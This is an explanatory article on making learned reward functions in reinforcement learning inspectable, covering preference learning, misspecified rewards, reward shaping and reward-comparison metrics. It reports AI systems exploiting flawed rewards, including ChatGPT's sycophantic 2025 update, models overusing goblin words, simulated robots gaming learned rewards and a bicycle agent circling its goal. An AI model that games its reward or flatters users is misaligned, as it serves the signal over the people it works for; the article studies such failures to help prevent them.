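# Interpretable Objectives in Reinforcement Learning: Making Learned Reward Functions Open to Inspection

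## Learned rewards and how they go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. A reward function gives a number to each step the agent takes, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is therefore the agent's objective. In a video game, the designer can usually write it down because the game keeps score. Most tasks outside games have no score, so developers now often learn the reward function from human judgements and store it in a neural network, whose numerical parameters nobody can read as a statement of aims. Research on interpretable objectives tries to make such a reward function open to inspection, either by learning it in a form people can read or by analysing the network after training.

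### The basic vocabulary

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the standard terms with the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's current temperature, and the *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a sensible one turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

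Suppose the room gains 2°F in each step with the heater on and loses 2°F in each step with it off, and the reward depends on the temperature at the end of the step. Starting from 65°F, the sensible policy takes the room to 67, 69, 71 and back to 69. This sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. Its rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and their sum, 3, is the *return*. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the return would be 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.44.

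The *value* of an action, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and then following the policy. With four steps left and no discounting, turning the heater on at 65°F has a value of 3. Turning it off has a value of 1, because the room drops to 63°F and takes the three remaining steps to reach 69°F. Both actions earn an immediate reward of 0, and their values differ because of the rewards in later steps, so a person who reads only the rewards does not yet know what the agent will do.

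### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks such as scrambling an egg, where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. The researchers asked people to watch two short clips of an agent and choose the better one, a choice called a *preference label*. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological literature showing that people find comparisons easier than scores, partly because they don't have to keep a fixed scale in mind.

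Turning choices into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write G(A) and G(B) for the undiscounted returns of two trajectories. The model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)))]

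Let A be the thermostat trajectory above, which has a return of 3. Let B be the trajectory of a clumsier agent that turns the heater on, off, on and on again. The room goes from 65°F to 67, 65, 67 and 69, for a return of 1. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, the formula gives a probability of 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88, that a person chooses A. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 103 and 101 would give the same probability.

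In practice the choices are known but the returns are not, so training uses the formula to infer the returns from the choices. The loss for one pair is −log P, where P is the probability that the current reward function assigns to the choice the person made. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.13; if the person chose B, it is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward function's parameters to lower the total loss over all labelled pairs. The result is a *reward model*, a reward function learned from data.

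Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent trained on rewards from the current reward model, people compared clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 0.88 above to 0.84 and caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however much the clips' predicted rewards differ.

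### The same recipe for language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is a whole response. Lambert explains that in the usual set-up the response does not determine the next prompt and the reward comes once, for the complete response, so the return is a single score. Developers build the reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a number. They then train the whole network on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT, whose method it reused for ChatGPT.

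Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. The label doesn't record whether the reason was accuracy, length or the polite caveat, so the reward model has to learn that from other pairs.

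In its simple last step, such a reward model multiplies each feature in a list by a weight and adds up the results. The features are harder to understand because they are the network's internal activity and have no names. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Once they have the reward model, developers train the language model to score highly on it. They normally subtract a penalty from the score, and this penalty grows as the language model's responses drift from those it gave before this training. They do this because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and strong optimisation tends to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

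### Where misspecified rewards come from

A *misspecified reward* ranks some behaviours differently from how a stakeholder would. A stakeholder is anyone with a claim to judge the objective, such as a developer, a user or a person the system affects. A reward learned from people can still be misspecified.

One cause is unrepresentative data. Suppose every thermostat trajectory comes from a cold winter in which the room never passes 71°F. The rule "the warmer the better" then agrees with most of the labels. For instance, it ranks A above B because A's temperatures sum to 276 and B's to 268. No label shows that a room can be too warm, because nobody compared a comfortable room with an overheated one.

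Labels can also be biased or mistaken. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one person to the next, while the standard method fits a single reward to everyone. Flawed feedback can matter in deployed systems too. An update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, one of several changes was an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, quotes the company's view that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not blame the clicks alone, though a click of approval is plainly an imperfect sign of a good answer.

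Even careful labels mislead if the learner has the wrong model of how people choose. A judge who remembers only the end of each thermostat clip would be indifferent between trajectories A and B, because both finish at 69°F. A learner using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people weigh every step, would treat that indifference as evidence that A and B have equal returns.

There is some theoretical dispute about how much damage such an error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's behaviour is altered at exactly the situations in the dataset. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition on how choices respond to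 reward, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They found that many natural biases meet this condition, but they also give a simple navigation example that breaks it. Their results concern rewards inferred from demonstrations of a task, so applying them to preference labels requires further argument.

The remaining cause is *causal confusion*, which means rewarding something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data. In a recent case, OpenAI noticed that its models mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often, especially under a "Nerdy" personality setting that called for playful language. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the company compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found one reward signal that scored outputs with them higher than otherwise similar ones. The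 creatures had plausibly accompanied the playfulness that the signal was meant to reward.

### The study by Tien and colleagues

Evidence of this kind was anecdotal until Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their three simulated robot tasks were reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward. They trained an expert policy on it, added varying amounts of random action to produce trajectories ranging from excellent to useless, and labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories according to the true reward. They then fitted a reward model to the labels, trained a new policy on that model, and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

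| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Task success, trained on learned reward | Task success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models predicted the labels well but still produced poor policies. In the feeding task, nearly every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between spoon and mouth is equivalent to the distance. The learned reward tracked the signed difference, so it gave its highest scores to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, high arm speed correlated slightly with high reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

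Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a great deal in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the misleading input was also relevant. When they hid the food's position from the feeding reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same information hidden, succeeded 99% of the time. Noisy labels made the policies much worse while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. The labels were synthetic and the reward networks small, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's language models. The lasting result is that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good reward, because the held-out pairs come from the same narrow range of behaviour as the training pairs and optimisation soon leaves that range.

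An agent can also pick up the wrong goal when its reward is right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a follow-up from 2024, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024)

 treats this as a separate problem, goal misgeneralisation. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end during training. Agents there can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, although the reward for the coin was correct all along. Reading the reward would not reveal that fault.

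### Why watching the trained agent is not enough

The obvious way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch a few rollouts, or runs of the finished policy, but this reveals problems late. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, point out that developers often have to run the whole resource-intensive process of reinforcement learning before they can tell whether a reward matches human preferences. Tien and colleagues needed a million training steps for each policy, even in small simulations. With large models, the delay can also let a problem carry over into the next model. OpenAI removed the signal that favoured goblins, but according to its *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees testing the new model saw the goblins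 again.

When a trained policy behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or training may have failed to find a policy that scores well on it. Tien and colleagues could tell which because they had a competent policy for comparison. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the spinning arm a return of 45.0 and the competent arm 3.4, so training had found a policy that scored well and the reward was wrong. A developer without a competent policy cannot make this comparison.

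Good behaviour is even harder to interpret, because a policy can perform well when its learned reward is wrong. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*. For example, the "warmer is better" thermostat might control a heater so weak that running it constantly just holds the house at 71°F in winter. The agent never turns the heater off, but an observer would see no problem until spring, when the house could overheat. Kalra and Brown found a case of silent misalignment in a pole-balancing task, where the learned reward largely ignored one of the two conditions for success.

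In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested a learned reward for hidden faults by freezing it and training a new agent on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of comparisons improved its performance but made the new agents worse. The researchers suspect that clips from the skilled agent showed mostly good running, so the reward model had little information about the clumsy movements untrained agents make. The original agent no longer made those movements, so watching it could not expose the gap. The researchers did not see this effect in their simpler grid environments, and they leave open whether it holds for larger tasks. Retraining from scratch is a stricter test than watching the original agent, but it requires another full training run, and the researchers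 could score the new agents only because they already knew the true reward.

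## What makes an objective inspectable

Reading a reward before training an agent on it would avoid the expense of finding faults through retraining. People use the word "interpretable" for rewards that are readable in quite different ways, however, so it helps to define the aim exactly. An objective is fully inspectable when it has five properties:

- its form is small enough to read;
- its terms mean something to the reader;
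- it is the function that training actually optimises, not an approximation;
- it is complete, so nothing that affects the reward is missing from the display;
- the reader can work out what behaviour it favours.

A reward can have any four of these and lack the fifth.

### The five properties, one at a time

A large objective can be hard to inspect even when each part of it is clear. A heating schedule with a separate target temperature for every minute of the year would be exact and complete, and anyone could see what it favours at a given moment. But it would have 525,600 lines, so a reviewer could easily miss a wrong target in August.

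How large a reward function a person can understand depends on what its parts contain. Bewley and colleagues learned *reward trees*, which are decision trees where a series of yes-or-no tests leads to a leaf holding one reward value. The tests used hand-chosen measurements of an aircraft's flight, and the researchers judged trees of about 20 leaves small enough to understand as a whole. But Kalra and Brown trained a 16-leaf tree on images of handwritten digits and found it hard to say exactly how the tree sorted the images.

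A reward with only one term may still be meaningless to the reader. Suppose a camera is pointed at a wall thermometer, and the reward is 1 whenever pixel 212 of the image is dark. The rule is short and exact, and a reader can see from it that the agent will try to keep pixel 212 dark, but not whether a dark pixel means the room is warm.

A clear display can also misrepresent the reward that the agent receives. Kalra and Brown's trees have a "soft" output, which averages the values of all the leaves according to the probability of reaching each one, and a "hard" output, which uses only the most probable leaf. If a tree has leaves with values 0 and 1, and a state has a 60% probability of reaching the leaf with value 1, a person who follows the most probable path reads a reward of 1. An agent trained on the soft output receives 0.6 and can still gain by raising that probability. In the two Atari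 video games that Kalra and Brown tried, the trees' best results came from the soft output, which people can't trace to a few decisions.

Completeness is a problem for rubrics, which are lists of plain-language criteria for scoring a language model's responses. Imagine a rubric with three items: the answer names the right capital, it has fewer than 50 words, and its tone is appropriate. The first two are fully stated. For the third, whoever or whatever does the grading must supply a standard of appropriateness, and that standard is part of the reward without being on the page. (A reward can be complete in this sense and still omit something people care about, which is a separate problem.)

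The last property is easy to overlook, because a reader may understand every word of a reward and still not foresee its effects. Return to the thermostat, whose room warms or cools by 2°F in each step. Keep its reward of 1 for being within two degrees of 70°F, but subtract 0.6 for each step of heating. With four steps left and the room at 65°F, the best plan heats for three steps and earns 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. If the room starts at 63°F, heating throughout earns only 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and every other plan that uses the heater also earns less than zero. The agent therefore heats the cool room and leaves the colder one alone. I doubt many readers would

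 guess this from the formula alone.

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) list three reasons why simply showing someone the reward may fail: this difficulty, too many features, and features that people can't interpret. They propose testing readers on behaviour as well as on content, for example by asking which of two trajectories the reward favours.

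### Readable rewards and explanations made afterwards

An *intrinsically interpretable reward* is a reward function that people can read directly, so they see what training optimises. A *post hoc explanation* describes a reward that nobody can read directly, and is produced after training. It may be global, covering the whole function, or local, covering a single output.

Researchers judge a post hoc explanation partly by its fidelity, or how closely it matches the original model's outputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin et al., 2022), which reviews work on policies, points out that even a simple model with reasonable fidelity explains the approximation, not the original policy.

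The same caution applies to rewards, and optimisation adds a further difficulty. A summary might agree with a neural reward model on 99% of ordinary states, but training still uses the neural model and pushes the agent towards the states that model scores highest. Those states may well be among the 1% where the summary and the model disagree. In the feeding task that Tien and colleagues studied, "closer to the mouth is better" would have described nearly all the training data, but the learned reward was highest when the spoon was behind the head.

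In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) avoid the approximation by converting a learned reward into a simpler one with the same optimal policies. Their method works on any reward model, including a neural network. They acknowledge that the simpler version may be easier or harder to optimise, so an agent trained on it might in practice learn a different policy.

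Intrinsic methods close that gap, but developers must choose the readable form before training, and that form may be too simple to capture what people want.

### Reading the reward or reading the policy

Much more research has gone into explaining policies than rewards. For a thermostat, a policy explanation might be "it turns the heater on below 70°F", and a reward explanation might be "it is rewarded for keeping the room within two degrees of 70°F". Kalra and Brown argue that the policy explanation shows only what triggers an action, while the reward explanation gives the reason the agent learned it.

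Policy explanations have the advantage of describing what the agent will actually do, so they can expose failed training or goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, even when the reward is correct. Sanneman and Shah treat demonstrations of behaviour as another way to explain a reward. They predicted that listing features and weights would work better for simple tasks and that demonstrations would work better for complex ones, and they proposed an experiment to test this.

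### Whether a reward carries over to new bodies and environments

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, provides another argument for studying rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose an electrician wires a new heater backwards, so that "on" cools the room. The old policy now makes a cold room colder, but the old reward still describes a comfortable room, so an agent can learn a new policy from it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a reward may need extending if the new environment has new states.

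Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned reward on a simulated four-legged robot. They learned the reward from demonstrations of running, then shrank and disabled two front legs. A policy trained from scratch on the learned reward scored 130.3 by turning to face forwards and crawling on the hind legs. A policy copied from the demonstrations scored −58.8 and failed to move forwards. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward transferred only partly to the altered robot.

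That success depended on Fu and colleagues basing the reward only on the state, not on the action. A reward that includes actions can merely restate a policy. For example, "Gain 1 for switching the heater on below 70°F" works with the old heater but produces the wrong behaviour with the reversed one. In a maze task, rewards that included actions encouraged the agent to repeat its old path after the researchers moved a wall to block it.

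Restricting the reward to states is not always enough, because demonstrations may contain too little information. If a heater is too weak to affect the room, an expert's use of it doesn't show what temperature the expert wants. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a formal example with two states, one of which the expert prefers. In both training environments, actions have little or no influence on the next state, so the opposite of the true reward fits the demonstrations almost perfectly. An agent trained on that opposite reward does badly in a third environment, where actions do affect the next state.

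Demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can reduce the ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learning program choose where the expert should demonstrate next. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with, although their theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. However, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, within its framework, no method can guarantee transfer to every possible environment or discount factor.

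The argument from transfer is therefore strong for the correct reward but much weaker for a learned reward that only fits the data, which is a reason to inspect the learned reward. Someone who sees that a thermostat's reward refers to the heater rather than the temperature has cause for concern before installing the thermostat in another house.

### What different readers need

A reward may be inspectable for one stakeholder but not for another. Suppose a care home trains its heating system on the reward with the 0.6 charge, and some rooms stay cold.

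An engineer debugging the system needs the exact function used in training and the reward it gave at each step. Being able to trace a reward to the data behind it also helps. In Bewley and colleagues' trees, each leaf's value is a weighted average over the trajectories that passed through it, so an engineer can look up those trajectories.

A nurse, as the domain expert, needs to check how much warmth the system will give up to save energy, and for which residents. The figure of 0.6 is little use to her unless she can see its consequences. An outside auditor must also check that the displayed reward is complete and is the one the system uses, since a developer could show a cleaned-up version. A resident mainly wants to know why her own room is cold and what would change that, so a local explanation of one decision may be more useful to her than the whole reward function.

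### The case for inspectable objectives, in five premises

Bewley and colleagues describe a learned reward as an explanatory model of people's preferences, a normative model for the agent, and the causal link between the two. If that link contains an error, people who can read it might repair it before it affects behaviour. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The learned reward may be wrong.
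2. The error shows in the displayed form.
3. The reader recognises it as an error.
4. The reader can correct it.
5. The agent's behaviour then follows the correction.

The argument works only if all of them hold. If each held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, all of them would hold in only about a third of cases.

An error in a learned reward can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. In the small grid worlds of *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward differed substantially from the true one, yet policies trained on the two earned almost identical returns. A critic could argue that many such errors are harmless, so developers should test behaviour and ignore oddities in the reward that don't affect it. But the paper also describes a changed environment in which its learned reward would direct the agent to an object that destroys the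 goal, so the strength of this argument depends on how much conditions will change.

The second premise may fail because an error can be spread so thinly across a reward function that no single line is wrong. Jenner and Gleave simplified rewards learned from preferences in a grid world with a single goal square. This tended to make the goal somewhat more visible, but the displayed rewards remained noisy and hard to understand. An omitted consideration is even harder to see because nothing in the reward function represents it.

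Readers have difficulty recognizing a mistake in a learned reward function when they don't already know the answer. Kalra and Brown displayed game images that their tree for Beam Rider, a shooting game, sorted towards high and low rewards. They noticed that the tree gave no reward to images in which the player had just destroyed an enemy ship. They had to investigate further to find a likely cause, which was that the screen flashes yellow both when an enemy explodes and when the player loses a life. They knew the rules of the game, but a reader judging a less familiar task might accept a plausible mistake.

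Someone who finds an error in a reward function may not know how to fix it. Lowering the care home's heating charge from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the agent heat the 63°F room, since four steps of heating now earn 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. But it also makes the agent heat a 65°F room with only two steps left, for a single comfortable step at the end, which it would not have done before. Kalra and Brown leave repairing a misaligned tree to future work. An auditor who can block deployment can reject a bad reward without knowing how to fix it.

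Even a well-corrected reward might fail to train new agents from scratch, as did some of the learned rewards that McKinney and colleagues tested. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary. It describes a method that adds a learned correction to a faulty reward. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as they used during the repair, because the correction may not remain valid under longer optimisation. Their corrections also came from an algorithm, so the results don't show how well agents would follow an edit made by a person who had read the reward.

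## Why the same objective can be written in many ways

Many different reward functions produce the same best policy, and many fit the same preference labels, so training may arrive at a correct one that looks wrong to a reader. Readers need to know which differences between reward functions affect behaviour before they treat an odd number as an error.

### Potential-based shaping

Developers often add rewards for progress, because an agent that earns nothing until the end of a task learns slowly. *Potential-based shaping* is a way of doing this that leaves the best policies unchanged. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from state s to state s' with

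r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

For example, a corridor might have four places in a row: A, B, C and the goal. There is no discounting (γ = 1). Every run starts at A and ends at the goal. The reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for any other step. We then assign the four places potentials of 0, 4, 1 and 0.

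| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| B to C | 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 | −3 |
| C to goal | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent's aim is to reach B and that the goal is worthless. But the total is still 1, because the agent gives up B's potential as soon as it moves on. In general, shaping adds the following to the return of a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

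[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The last term is zero if final states have a potential of zero, and it approaches zero in an endless discounted run. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent doesn't control where it starts.

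The subtraction also stops the agent from collecting the same potential twice. Walking from A to B and back earns 4 − 4 = 0. If a developer instead gave a reward of 4 for each arrival at B, the agent could keep earning reward by going back and forth between A and B. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it.

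*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced known faults of this kind to bonuses that lacked the potential-based form, and proved that no other kind of added reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Equivalent rewards can still affect learning differently. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial Q-values. In the corridor, the shaped agent learns as though its initial value estimate for B were 4 instead of 0. A well-chosen potential therefore speeds up learning, while a poor one may slow it down.

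### What the data leave open

A learned reward can contain a potential that nobody added. Training produces a reward that fits the data, but several rewards may fit equally well no matter how much data there is, in which case the reward is only *partially identifiable*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable under each common kind of data.

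Demonstrations of ideal behaviour leave much about the reward undetermined. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives an example with three states, in which the learned reward correctly ranks the user's favourite state first but puts the other two in the wrong order. The agent goes to the favourite with the correct reward or the learned one. If that state later becomes unreachable, the agent with the learned reward goes to the state the user likes least.

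With preference labels, the ambiguity depends on what people compare. Short clips can reveal a potential, but complete runs from the same start cannot, because shaping shifts all their returns by the same amount. For example, suppose a person compares the step from A to B with the step from C to the goal. Under the original reward these earn 0 and 1, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person picks the second clip 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward they earn 4 and 0, and the prediction falls to 2%.

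Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of clips of every length would determine the reward for every possible step. The proof requires people to choose exactly as the assumed model of human choice describes, including how often they make mistakes. The frequency of mistakes shows how much better one clip is than another, whereas error-free choices would show only which is better.

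Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues found this to be true of most kinds of data when the use is finding the best policy in the training environment. It can be false for other uses. Suppose a heater lights on only half of all attempts. A reward of 1 when it lights has the same expected value as a reward of 0.5 for every attempt, so the two produce the same behaviour. After a repair that makes the heater light every time, the first reward has twice the expected value of the second, which could change whether the heater is worth using.

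Reading a reward function demands more of it than training on it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred preferences need to be the demonstrator's real ones if the goal is to understand the demonstrator, but not if the goal is only to imitate them. A reader of the shaped corridor reward, for example, cannot infer that anyone valued B. It is safer to rely on features that all the equivalent versions share, up to scale, such as the difference in return between two complete runs from the same start or, without discounting, the total reward around a loop.

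### Rewriting a reward before displaying it

Jenner and Gleave search the set of equivalent rewards for one that is easy to read. Their program adjusts the potential Φ to minimise a cost J:

minimise J(r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)) over Φ

The experiments used two kinds of cost. The sparsity cost is the average absolute value of the reward, which is low when most steps earn nothing. The smoothness cost is the average absolute change in reward from one step to the next. Each also has a logarithmic version, which replaces an absolute value x with log(1 + x). The potential is a table of numbers in small environments and usually a small neural network in larger ones, and the program improves it by gradient descent. Unlike pruning a reward tree, which simplifies by changing the reward, this process preserves the best policies.

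For the three steps along the corridor, the average size of the shaped reward is (4 + 3 + 0)/3, or about 2.3, and that of the original is about 0.3. The search would therefore move away from the confusing version, but it might not end at the original. If the potentials at A and the goal stay at 0 and those at B and C are set to 1/3 and 2/3, each step earns 1/3. This version has the same average size as the original and is smoother because it doesn't fluctuate, but the original, with its single reward of 1, has a lower logarithmic sparsity cost. Both are reasonable descriptions of the objective, and Jenner and Gleave suggest showing users the results of several costs.

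They tested the method on 10-by-10 grids. One reward function gave a reward for reaching a goal square, and another favoured a diagonal path to it. They disguised each function with potentials, some based on distance from the goal and some random, and the method recovered something close to the original. This was a fairly easy test, because each disguised function was exactly equivalent to a simple one. Learned rewards were harder, as those learned from preferences stayed noisy, as described in the previous section, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward.

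In mountain car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, Jenner and Gleave trained one reward model on labels from the true reward and another on labels from the true reward shaped by the value of each state, to imitate people who give credit for progress. Their preprocessing method simplified both models, especially the second, but some noise remained. Because the method had produced clean results from shaped versions of the true reward, the researchers concluded that the remaining noise was probably real error. Preprocessing is useful even when the result is still noisy, because it removes some of the oddities that cannot affect the best policy. The researchers judged the plots themselves, so the study doesn't show that other readers would find more errors.

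### Measuring whether two rewards really differ

Gleave and colleagues devised a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for a random step out of state s, and M is the average of m over all states. A high potential at s' raises the reward for entering s' and lowers the average reward for leaving it, so the two effects cancel.

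In the corridor, the averages cover steps between any two of the four places, including staying put and impossible jumps. If the original reward is 1 for any step that ends at the goal, m is 0.25 everywhere, and the step from C to the goal has a standard value of 1 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.75. Under the shaped reward, m is 1.5 at the goal and 0.5 at C, while M is still 0.25, so the standard value is again 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75.

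EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling. *STARC* (2023) extends this to a family of distances that map each set of equivalent rewards to one representative and then normalise it.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent had to steer around a wall. They sampled steps from random movement, measured how far each reward was from the true one, and trained new policies on each reward. In this maze, returns closer to zero are better.

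| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return in training maze | Return with wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
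| "Mirage", designed to fool the test | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The EPIC distance predicted success for all the learned rewards, even in the altered maze. Mirage matched the true reward except near one spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. Random movement rarely reached that spot. When the researchers added steps from an expert policy to the sample, the distance rose to 0.40. A small EPIC distance can therefore miss an important difference between two rewards if the sample contains few of the steps where they differ.

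*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a related objection. The standard form uses rewards for steps that never occurred in training, like the corridor's impossible jumps, and a learned reward may be very inaccurate on those steps.

EPIC also needs a reference reward, and the true reward is seldom available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards that are close together, so that people can learn something about the whole group from an explanation of one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead compare a reward's ranking of trajectories with a person's. Their score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is also unaffected by shaping.

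### When the learned function is an advantage

All these methods assume that the learned function is a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that it often isn't. In their example, every step earns −1, so two clips that are both two steps long have the same total of −2. One clip follows the best route, and the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than the best route would. Most people would presumably prefer the first, but the standard model predicts an even split because it counts only the reward inside the clips. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, or how far the decisions fall short of the best ones. In earlier work, their group found that this model fitted a set of human preferences better than the standard one.

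If people do judge by regret, the usual training method learns the *optimal advantage*, which is the Q-value of an action minus the Q-value of the best action. For the thermostat at 65°F with four steps left, the Q-values of 3 for heating and 1 for not heating become advantages of 0 and −2. Someone reading these numbers would see a penalty for leaving the heater off, but nothing about which temperature is comfortable. The function is close to a policy written as numbers, and it would be wrong for the heater wired backwards.

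The exact advantage still produces the best policies in the original environment. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the reward r plus the value of the next state under the best policy is the Q-value of the action. Subtracting the value of the current state gives the advantage, so the advantage is the reward shaped with each state's value as its potential. Preprocessing could therefore recover a readable reward in principle, and the second mountain car model was close to this case.

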